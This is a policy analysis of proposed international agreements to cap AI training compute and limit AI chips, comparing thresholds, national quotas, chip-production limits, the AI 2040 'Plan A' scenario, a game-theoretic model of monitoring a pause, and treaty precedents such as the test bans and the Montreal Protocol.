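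The most awkward disagreements for a treaty are over middle-sized countries. South Korea was among the three largest users of electricity for AI in 2024, according to Xie and colleagues. But *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) lists it with Australia and Italy as a country with no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. Forecasts also differ. Epoch AI lists a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which is twice what Xie and colleagues expect for all of China in 2030. Negotiators drawing up a list of required members could be confident about the first two countries but probably not about the next eight.

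### Two thresholds and a council of two

Scher and colleagues' November 2025 draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²² FLOP. They chose low thresholds because nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and they think a limit that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. The ban would start a little below the compute used to train several existing models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

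An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could later admit other states that have significant power or particular leverage over AI development. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changing the agreement, so that it can be updated quickly as technology changes. The council would therefore have more power than the three founders of the 1963 test ban, who could veto an amendment but needed a majority of the members to pass one. A country that joined the AI agreement might later have to accept a lower threshold because Washington and Beijing had agreed on it.

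The main text of the proposal does not mention a minimum participation rule. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China that adds as many other countries as possible over time. If the agreement could start with those two alone, no third country could delay it, and India could not be in the position it had in 1996. The United States and China would each have a veto, which is hard to avoid when they have most of the world's capacity.

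### Why most countries could sign

Because the cap is the same for every member, any state could join later without changing the others' limits or requiring new negotiations.

Most governments would also give up very little at first. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a census of the AI chips that cloud companies rent out. The census divides the world into a "Compute North" with enough chips to develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mostly just run finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. A country in the Compute Desert could give up large training runs as easily as Ghana, which had no nuclear weapons, could give up nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

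Cost would also keep most universities and small companies below the cap. A run of 10²³ FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), so a run at the cap would cost millions, which few of them spend on one model. The lower threshold would affect more of them, because a run of 10²² FLOP might cost only tens of thousands of dollars. For a country with good universities and no large AI company, having to get approval for such runs could be a heavier burden than the ban itself.

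The small countries' signatures would do more for an AI cap than they did to reduce fallout under the 1963 test ban, because a developer does not need to own chips or be near them. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. A company that could not train a large model at home could rent chips in a country outside the treaty, if that country had enough of them. Each new member removes one possible location, provided it checks what foreign customers do in its data centres.

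The United States could cover some of these locations without waiting for their governments. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If Washington applied the cap to these five companies wherever they operate, it would reach many data centres abroad. The 1963 treaty did something similar when it forbade members to take part in tests in other countries. But host governments might resent American rules on their territory, and the rules would not apply to data centres owned by local companies or by the governments themselves.

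### A thousand chips for 23 days

The countries with the largest shares of computing capacity matter most, but a small share doesn't mean a treaty can leave a country out. A thousand H100s, each running at half its top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days. At the price Scher and colleagues give, these chips cost about $31 million in total.

A forbidden run would take about 1,000 H100-equivalents, one twenty-thousandth of the 20 million that Epoch AI estimated for the whole world. By the 2030 figures, a treaty would need more than ten countries to cover 95 percent of capacity. The remaining 5 percent would be about a million H100-equivalents, enough for a thousand forbidden runs at once. A small nuclear testing programme caused only a small part of the harm from fallout, but a small share of the world's AI chips can produce a model that breaks the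 cap.

Not every breach of the cap would be a catastrophe. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the proposed limit and did not cause one. The limit has a safety margin, so a country outside the agreement that trained a model slightly above it would weaken the agreement without necessarily defeating its purpose. The countries that must join are those that could train a dangerous model, and their number depends on how much compute training one takes.

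Suppose it begins at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the cap. A run of that size would take about 64,000 H100s a year, which rules out most countries today. But Epoch AI's list of planned clusters includes sites in India, France, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates that would each have more than a million H100-equivalents. The Indian site, which Reliance Industries plans to build in Gujarat, could perform 10²⁷ operations in about three weeks. Companies may never finish some of these sites, and Epoch describes several of the figures as very rough. But if the plans went ahead, the treaty would need at least these five countries as well as its two founders.

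Government policy partly determines where companies build data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that keeping AI chips in fewer countries, for example through export controls, reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy instead recommend a coalition that shares the work of building AI infrastructure, which would spread chips across more countries. They argue that no single democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. Allies with large data centres might be easier to persuade than rivals, but each would still have to ratify the agreement, and an election could reverse its position.

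Developers can also divide a run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state evading a ban would secretly split its run among groups of perhaps 5,000 chips, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres. If the sites were in three countries, each government might see only a part of the run that fell below the limit. The cap would have to count all the operations that went into a model, wherever they took place, and members would have to share what they knew about their customers.

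### Fewer chips each year

More countries will be able to train a given model even if none of them buys another chip, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall to a third each year. At that rate, they fall 81-fold in four years. The table applies the rate to a run at the cap, assuming 23 days of training on H100s at the same price throughout.

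| Years from the start | FLOP for the same capability | H100s needed | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 1,000 | $31 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 333 | $10 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 111 | $3.5 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 37 | $1.2 million |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 12 | $390,000 |

By the fourth year the run is barely above the lower threshold, and about two months later it would need no approval. Its dozen chips would also be few enough that the draft's rule on chip clusters would let them stay outside monitored buildings. Any country with a university could then train a model that only well-funded companies can train under the cap today.

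The result depends heavily on how fast the requirement falls. After four years, the same run would still need about 63 chips if the requirement only halved each year, but fewer than two if it fell to a fifth each year. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They also warn that AI systems may speed up AI research, which would make a rate measured before 2024 too low.

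The council could lower the thresholds as methods improved, but to keep pace with the estimate it would have to divide them by three every year. After four years the ban would begin at about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, and a run of that size costs perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. A uniform rule that had placed almost no burden on most members would then restrict universities and start-ups in countries that had signed because they trained nothing large. Those countries would have had little say in the decision. The 1963 test ban never had this problem because nobody had to tighten it to keep it working.

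Scher and colleagues would try to stop the requirement from falling by prohibiting research that makes general AI models more capable. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, which would limit how many countries could use cheaper training. But a research ban is harder to open to every country than a training cap, because members would have to restrict what scientists may study and let others interview them. The researchers are also more widely spread than the chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI research is becoming more geographically distributed, and that China leads in the number of publications. A treaty that depended on a research ban would therefore need some countries from the start that a training cap alone could add later.

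### How long two countries could wait

An agreement could start with the United States and China, then bring in the rest before their developers catch up. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, but that the next closest developer would take a couple of years if both countries paused. They therefore regard both countries as essential members and want the halt to cover every country eventually.

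These estimates cover only the time an outsider would need to reach the 2025 frontier. Scher and colleagues admit that it is unclear how much longer it would need to build an AI far beyond human ability. An outsider might slow down once the leaders stopped, because it would have no new American or Chinese results to learn from. But an outsider with money could hire researchers whose work the treaty had banned at home.

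Two years would be long enough for a treaty like the 1963 test ban, which more than a hundred governments signed within three months, but too short for one like the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took more than four years to enter into force after it opened for signature. Over the same two years, the estimated efficiency gains would cut the computing needed for a given model ninefold, so the number of countries to persuade would grow during the talks. If the treaty bound nobody until ten or twenty named states had ratified it, waiting for them could easily take the whole two years.

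Scher and colleagues are optimistic that the two founders, the United States and China, could use their influence to bring in nearly all other states. They suggest offering new members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing sanctions where that is not enough. The test bans give this view some support, because most countries quickly followed the superpowers. But influence did not persuade France, China or, later, India, which wanted the tests that the treaties banned. Scher and colleagues also say that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt, so the coalition does not yet have its founders.

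### Would a cap freeze the leaders' advantage?

A country about to build its first large AI clusters could object to a cap much as India objected to the test ban in 1996. The leading countries have already trained models above 10²⁴ FLOP and could go on using them, while a latecomer could not train its own. India could easily make the same objection to a cap, since it now has a gigawatt cluster planned, and Xie and colleagues expect its electricity use for AI to grow almost tenfold between 2024 and 2030.

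The leaders would make a sacrifice too. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. American companies have the largest training programmes, so a ban would stop more of their work than anyone else's. But this does not answer the latecomer's complaint, because the Indians would still lose the chance to build what the Americans already have.

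The freeze is easier to accept for AI than it would be for nuclear weapons because a country without a large model can use one trained elsewhere, while a country without nuclear test data in 1963 could not borrow another country's. Anybody can download DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both of which are above the cap. The agreement would let members keep running existing models, and the offer of access to infrastructure would help poorer members do so. That may be enough for a government that mainly wants AI for its hospitals and tax offices.

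It would not be enough for a government that wants control, as de Gaulle did when he turned down Kennedy's offer in 1963. A state that relied on American or Chinese chips and models for its armed forces would depend on those two countries' goodwill, and the council could tighten the rules further without its consent. The draft also sets no end date for the freeze, which would last until the dangers had passed. That could take decades, and the suggested conditions for ending it include a long record of success in making AI systems safe. A latecomer might demand a timetable, as India did in 1996.

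Negotiators could reduce the inequality by setting the cap higher. The leaders have already passed the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, while everyone else would have to stop below it. A cap that nobody had yet reached would stop the leaders first, and other countries could keep training until they caught up. More of the likely holdouts could accept that rule, but it would let both the leaders and the latecomers train more powerful models than any that exist now, which the draft's low limit is meant to prevent. Giving countries such as India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates seats on the council would not raise the risk in the same way, though it would make the thresholds slower to change.

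## Could a ceiling on AI chips take in many states?

A training-run cap has one main number, and governments argue over how high to set it. Some ceilings on AI chips also have a single number, but others need one for each country. The table compares four designs.

| Design | Numbers to bargain over | Consent needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| National quotas | One for each country | Every country with a large stock of chips |
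| A ceiling for the United States and China only | Two | Those two |
| A limit on chip production | None for a complete halt; a share for each buyer if production continues | The few countries that make the chips |
| A limit on chips outside monitored sites | One for everybody | Any number of countries, if each admits inspectors |

Under national quotas, each new member needs an allowance, which either raises the world total or reduces another member's share. The limit on unmonitored sites also restricts what countries may own, but it can add members as easily as a test ban can, because Peru, for example, could accept it without changing what Japan may own.

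### Dividing 20 million chips

Suppose a treaty froze the world's stock of AI chips at 20 million H100-equivalents, its estimated size in May 2026. The United States has received 72 percent of the capacity added since 2022 and China about 10 percent, and these shares should roughly match what each holds now. The table divides the total in three ways, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Rule | United States | China | All others | Likely to refuse |
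|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present holdings | 14.4 | 2.0 | 3.6 | China, India, Gulf states |
| Equal shares for the two leaders, with the others unchanged | 8.2 | 8.2 | 3.6 | United States |
| Population | 0.8 | 3.4 | 15.8 | United States, Gulf states |

A freeze at current holdings would suit the United States best, but even American companies would dislike it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute in Washington, expects the largest of them to spend about $670 billion this year on computing clusters. China would be limited to a seventh of the American total, and Japan left a naval treaty that allowed it 60 percent of the American total. Middle-sized economies would object too. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts the European Union's share at 5 percent and warns that countries without their own AI risk dependence and coercion. It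 recommends that they pool their chips, researchers and data to build advanced models together, which a freeze would make much harder.

Equal shares for the United States and China would require the United States to give up 6.2 million H100-equivalents and let China add the same number. The other countries would keep what they have. China now has fewer chips than those countries combined, but it would then have more than twice their total.

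If the ceiling were divided among countries by population, the United States would lose about 94 percent of its chips. The United Arab Emirates, which plans one of the world's largest data centres, would be allowed about 27,000. India could have about 3.6 million, as many as all the countries outside the United States and China have now, but they would cost more than $110 billion at 2025 prices. Many poor countries could not afford the chips they were allowed and might want to sell their allowances to American companies. Trading would soften American opposition, but the companies would have to pay to keep chips they already own.

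Before dividing a ceiling into national quotas, negotiators would have to agree on which country's quota each chip counts toward. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing power keep some of it abroad. Amazon's chips in Ireland would count toward Ireland's quota if chips were assigned by location, but toward America's if they were assigned by ownership. Nobody has a complete list of owners, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of the total to "Other".

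Smuggling makes declared holdings a poor basis for quotas. By the middle estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), about a third of China's chips are smuggled. Beijing could admit to having them, or hide them and accept a quota about a third lower than if it had declared them.

### A ceiling for two countries

The United States and China could agree on a ceiling that applies only to the two of them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missiles. They would then have to settle one balance instead of dozens. But the American and Soviet arsenals were fairly similar, whereas the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China.

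Outsiders also matter more than they did in 1972, when British and French missiles equalled less than 4 percent of the superpowers' launchers. AI chips outside the United States and China equal about 22 percent of what those two countries have. Many belong to American companies or are in countries allied with the United States, so China would probably want to count them against the American limit, as the Soviet Union wanted to count British and French submarines.

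### Who makes the chips

Production of AI chips is more concentrated than ownership, so a limit on new chips could begin with fewer countries. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked to feed them data quickly.

| Step | Main companies | Countries |
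|---|---|---|
| Designing chips | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD; Huawei | United States; China |
| Making chips | TSMC; Intel; SMIC | Taiwan; United States; China |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung; Micron; CXMT | South Korea; United States; China |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands |

China has companies at most of these steps, but they produce little. Huawei once had TSMC make its AI chips and has since moved to the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *China GenAI*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) says Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

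Memory is the main obstacle for Huawei. Epoch AI finds that if Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Nvidia would then have 11 times as much usable memory and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

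The United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could limit most of the world's AI chip production without China. But Chinese factories would then be the only ones free to grow, and American companies would object. If China joined, these five governments might be enough to start a ceiling.

A complete halt to production would be a uniform rule, but if factories kept making some chips, somebody would have to decide who could buy them, and buyers would start bargaining over national shares again. A production limit also would not cover chips already in use. World capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so at that pace each year of delay would multiply the computing power outside the limit by 2.6.

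### Taiwan's signature

A production limit that left out Taiwan's TSMC would restrict very little. But Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China, most governments do not recognise it as a state, and it has no seat at the United Nations. The test ban's founders could leave Taiwan's status vague in 1963 because the treaty worked just as well whether or not Taiwan took part, whereas a chip agreement would depend on what happened inside Taiwan's factories.

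If the agreement named Taiwan among the states that must ratify, China would almost certainly refuse to sign. If it treated Taiwan's chip factories as Chinese, Taiwan would refuse, and the United States probably would too. Many people in Taiwan also believe that the world's need for its chips helps protect it from attack, so they might resist a limit on production however the agreement described Taiwan's status.

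Agreements can work around the legal problem. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", weeks after China became a member. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites even though Taiwan is not a member, under an agreement that includes the United States. A chip agreement could likewise apply to named factories or companies without addressing statehood.

Choosing inspectors might be harder, because Taiwan would not want Chinese officials in its most valuable factories. An international agency might be acceptable to both sides. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply, so China would at least have a reason to keep the factories running.

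### Sixteen chips outside the monitored sites

The 16-chip limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft is not a national quota, because a country could still own a million chips inside monitored facilities. A member with no large data centres would have to change little.

Countries with large data centres would have to accept a level of inspection that the 1963 test ban did not require. According to Scher and colleagues, intelligence agencies and police would look for undeclared chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips and would need to tell whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this work and reduce visits.

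Another uniform rule could restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links to one another but slow links to the outside. Such a group could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the code, which might make the rule easier to accept for a company or an army with secrets.

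A cheat could spread chips across many small sites. Sixty-three sites with 16 H100s each would have just over a thousand chips in total, enough to complete a training run at the draft's cap in about 23 days if the sites could work together efficiently. Slow links between the sites would make this harder, but methods for training across many sites are improving. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards because secret data centres may be hard to find.

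### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly supervise nearly all AI chips. *AI 2040* calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040.

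The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the chip rules in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, ordering designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers. They would then trace existing chips through company records and move them to data centres that each side could audit. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. Alexander thinks China might agree because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

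In the scenario, both countries would raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same rate, and neither would have a chip quota. The number of chips could keep growing as long as they went to audited sites. In an online discussion of the scenario, one contributor proposed "Plan A*", an alternative that would heavily restrict the supply of computing power instead of trying to stop better algorithms. The contributor thought this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

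The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. If China hid the remaining 1.5 percent of its 2 million H100-equivalents, it would have 30,000, enough to exceed the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a day. The group accepts this risk in Plan A because it calculates that a secret project of that relative size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

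The record of smuggling makes 98.5 percent look optimistic. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000. Cooperating governments would have better records than journalists do, but a government planning to cheat would withhold the records that would expose it.

Only two countries would really make decisions under Plan A. Alexander describes the others as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. He thinks including them is not strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. That may have been roughly true in 2026, but the data centres planned in India and the Gulf make it a risky assumption for the 2030s.

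Rodriguez and Cox describe an agreement with wider membership in their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. It would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain, and each would regulate its own companies.

One of the plan's safeguards would also need help from other countries. If the agreement collapsed, each side could disable the other's newer chips with remote switches, or destroy them in a third country without attacking its rival's territory. To make this possible, the United States might build data centres in Mongolia, and China might build them in Canada. Both host countries would have to agree to house data centres that a great power had reserved the right to destroy.

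### Less time to catch a cheat

Even if neither side cheats, a pause becomes harder to police as chips accumulate. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. In a simplified version, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, it catches a leader that has stopped after

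T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. G is the gap in capability, δ is the share of it that diffusion closes each month, and *a* is the speed of the follower's own research. Gan sets the full model's numbers so that catching up takes 12 months.

If both countries pause while still adding chips, the gap between them stays the same, but a follower that secretly restarts later has more chips to close it with. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. Under these assumptions, a follower that restarts after one year would need 8.61 months to catch up, and one that restarts after two years would need 5.74 months. The leader would have that long to discover the breach and restart its own programme.

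To find when an agreement would fail, Gan gives each country 2.5 points if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and the one that keeps pausing gets 0.6. If monitoring exposes the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both get 1. Monitoring that produces an average of *m* findings a month subtracts 27*m* points from each country's score.

Cheating stops being worthwhile when *m* is at least 0.383 divided by the months available to respond. The 0.383 is ln(2.2/1.5), where 2.2 is the gain over racing from cheating successfully and 1.5 is the gain from cooperating. Neither country will give up more than the 1.5 points it gains by cooperating, so *m* cannot exceed 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the response time is at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9.

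| Month of the pause | Months to catch up | Findings needed per month | Points left after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

By month 24, enough monitoring would leave each country with less than the 1 point it gets from racing. Plan A's pause would last five years, more than three times the 18.9 months in Gan's example.

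Deterrence in this model is also weaker than it sounds. At the start of the pause, monitoring would expose only 32 percent of cheating attempts in time, just enough to make cheating no better on average than cooperating. Catching 90 percent would take about six times as much monitoring, more than either country would pay for.

### How far to trust month 18.9

Gan calls the numbers illustrative. The values that the two countries place on survival and control are not based on evidence, and several other inputs come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Small changes to the inputs can greatly shift the date when the agreement fails. If the leader needed two months to restart, the agreement would fail at month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8, close to the end of the 36-month pause in the example, while doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the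 start. If both countries also did the same amount of safety research and could verify it, cooperation would be safer and could last until month 25.5.

Gan's assumption that computing power doubles every six months is probably too pessimistic. That rate means fourfold growth a year, while Epoch AI's figure is 2.6-fold, which implies a doubling about every nine months. Slower growth would give the agreement more time.

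The assumption that the follower's own research proceeds as if it had only 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power may be too optimistic, because China has about 14 percent of America's. By Gan's formula, 14 percent would make China's research about 37 percent as fast as the leader's. Gan tests followers whose research is 27 and 42 percent as fast, and their agreements fail at months 8.0 and 2.5 respectively. China would fall between these two cases if it used its chips as well as the United States and spent the same share of them on research.

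In the model, being overtaken is also a decisive loss. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out the whole pause would be overtaken but still reach the highest level of capability first. Cheating would then be worthwhile only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, perhaps for military use. The model also includes the cost of monitoring but not the secrets that inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

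### Does a training cap need a chip limit too?

Gan's argument applies to any ban on training that lets chips accumulate. The 16-chip rule would not solve the problem, because monitored sites could keep growing and a government could expel the inspectors and use the sites. In the model, the catch-up time shrinks only because computing power grows, so a freeze on chips would keep that time constant.

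Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that during the pause, more and more companies and countries would gather enough chips and software to break out of the ban very quickly. A cap that began with two members would then need to add countries whose chips had not mattered at the start.

Equal quotas would make a two-country agreement harder to keep. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Gan's example requires at least 6.89 months, so the agreement could not begin without cheaper monitoring. China would probably find equal quotas the fairest division, but they would also leave the United States the least time to respond if China cheated.

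A complete halt to chip production would stop growth in the stock of AI chips, and no one would have to negotiate quotas. Only a few governments would need to consent, but China would have to agree to keep a stock about a seventh the size of America's.

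## What can members do about states that stay outside?

China might well refuse a limit that left it with a seventh as many chips as America. The members of a treaty cannot bind a country that refuses to join, but they can make staying out harder or joining more attractive. *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023) finds that treaty provisions on outsiders most often call for members to encourage them to join, or to restrict trade with those that do not meet the treaty's standards. Governments have also paid reluctant states, withheld technology from them and occasionally bombed them.

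### Money and extra time

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. A country outside it could have kept making cheap CFCs while others paid to protect the ozone layer. Almost every country joined instead, and the encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol* reports 198 members.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year could delay the limits for ten years. The amended text, published as *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), required industrial countries to stop consuming the main CFCs by 1996 but let their factories make some for developing countries until 2010.

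China and India also wanted money and technology, and stayed out until they were offered both. In June 1990 the members set up a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' costs. They gave it $160 million for three years and promised $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined on 14 June 1991, according to the International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, and India followed a year later. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, credits the fund and the rules on sharing technology with much of the protocol's success, but doubts that other treaties can copy it. Paying countries to give up CFCs was easy because chemical companies were already developing substitutes and no government needed CFCs for its security.

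The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes similar rewards for AI. Its draft agreement offers members access to AI infrastructure, and in a reply to critics MIRI also proposes technical help for poorer countries. It expects small countries to hesitate because monitoring would cost them a lot relative to their economies. The draft partly addresses this concern by having the members of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, pay for the regular budget.

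A grace period would be riskier for AI than it was for CFCs. Ten more years of Indian refrigerators did a little more damage to the ozone layer, but a single training run above the cap might do irreversible harm. A safer version would let latecomers use monitored sites to train models about as capable as those anyone can already download. That would partly answer the complaint that a cap freezes the leaders' advantage, though the latecomers would keep the skills they learned.

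Rewards also encourage states to hold out. China and India were offered the extra $80 million because they had not joined, and a country with a large AI programme could ask for far more.

### Closing the market

The protocol also restricted trade. The 1987 text, in UNEP's *Article 4*, required members to stop importing CFCs from outsiders within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, it also barred the developing countries with the ten-year delay from exporting CFCs to outsiders, and this ban now covers every member. Members would later stop importing products that contained CFCs, so a country that stayed out to sell refrigerators would lose most of its customers. Members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible.

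A country could escape the restrictions without joining if it had reported its data and the members agreed that it was complying fully. Under the current text, also published by UNEP, a member that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as an outsider for that chemical, so a country that joins early but does not accept later limits still loses trade in the chemicals they cover.

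These restrictions would have had little effect if the members had been a few small countries. The protocol took effect only after at least eleven states or regional organisations, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it, so outsiders would lose a large market from the start. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, published studies of Thailand, India and South Korea, among others, and concluded that trade limits and rewards work best together. Trade limits give a country a reason to comply, and money helps it do so.

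For AI, MIRI suggests banning imports of AI services from outside countries, whose companies could otherwise undercut those that pay for safety and monitoring. This would hurt a country that hoped to sell AI abroad, but not one that wanted a powerful model for its own army. The ban would also be hard to enforce. Customs officers can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but they cannot tell whether a forbidden model helped to design a drug or write a program. Those products are more like the circuit boards that the ozone treaty's members did not restrict.

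### Withholding supplies

India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which SIPRI describes as an informal body that works by consensus. In 1992 its members agreed to supply reactors and fuel only to the five recognised nuclear powers and to countries that let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear facilities. India refused the inspections and lost most of its foreign supplies. It still built its own reactors and tested bombs in 1998, though it ran short of uranium.

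In September 2008 the group exempted India. The United States had pushed for this since 2005 because it wanted nuclear trade and a closer partnership with a rival of China. India promised to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to IAEA inspection and to keep its moratorium on nuclear tests. It did not have to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the test ban.

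The suppliers got inspectors into reactors that had been closed to inspection, and India has not tested since. But India could now import fuel for its power stations and save its own uranium for weapons, as critics had warned. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it, though China kept selling it reactors. SIPRI notes that India, once sceptical of the supplier groups, later joined some of them. China has kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India's case suggests that an important enough holdout can wait until its suppliers give in.

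A similar bargain for AI might give a holdout new chips in return for opening its commercial data centres to inspectors, while letting it keep its military ones closed. That would be a worse deal than the nuclear one, because a training run on about a thousand chips at a closed site could exceed the training cap in under a month.

Under Article I of the draft, only members could own or operate AI chips and chip-making equipment that might lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Members would refuse to sell either to outsiders. MIRI adds that chips wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider's stock would shrink. That would not be enough to hold the outsider back if training methods kept improving. If it lost a fifth of its chips each year while the computing needed to train a given model fell by two-thirds, its remaining chips could still do 2.4 times as much each year as the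 year before.

Existing American controls on chips for China are a poor guide to how such a rule would work, because China cannot end them by joining anything. SIPRI warns that when controls that apply to every buyer are used to sanction one country, other governments trust them less. The Trump administration has used its controls as leverage in trade talks. In 2025 it required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chips and then reversed the decision, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*. China has retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals. The two countries would have to stop using these controls against each other before they could found an AI agreement together.

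### Force

Neither test ban let its members attack a state that tested. Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues would let a member act against any state, inside or outside the agreement, if there was credible evidence that the state was trying, or about to try, to build superintelligence in violation of the draft's limits. The member could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and except in an emergency the member would first have to try milder steps such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The member would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and it could not take territory or aim to overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

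This power is broad because the draft defines any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. An outsider that trained a model with as much computing as DeepSeek-R1, four times the cap, could therefore become a target, although members would still have to show that an attack was necessary. A member could also attack without asking the council, which would review the attack afterwards. The council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each probably block a ruling against itself.

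The agreement could not oblige an outsider to obey the cap, so Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article refers to an armed attack, and lawyers who accept earlier action usually require that an attack be imminent. A training run fits neither description well. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Members could promise not to retaliate against each other, but they could not remove the target's right to defend itself, and their Charter obligations would override the agreement under Article 103.

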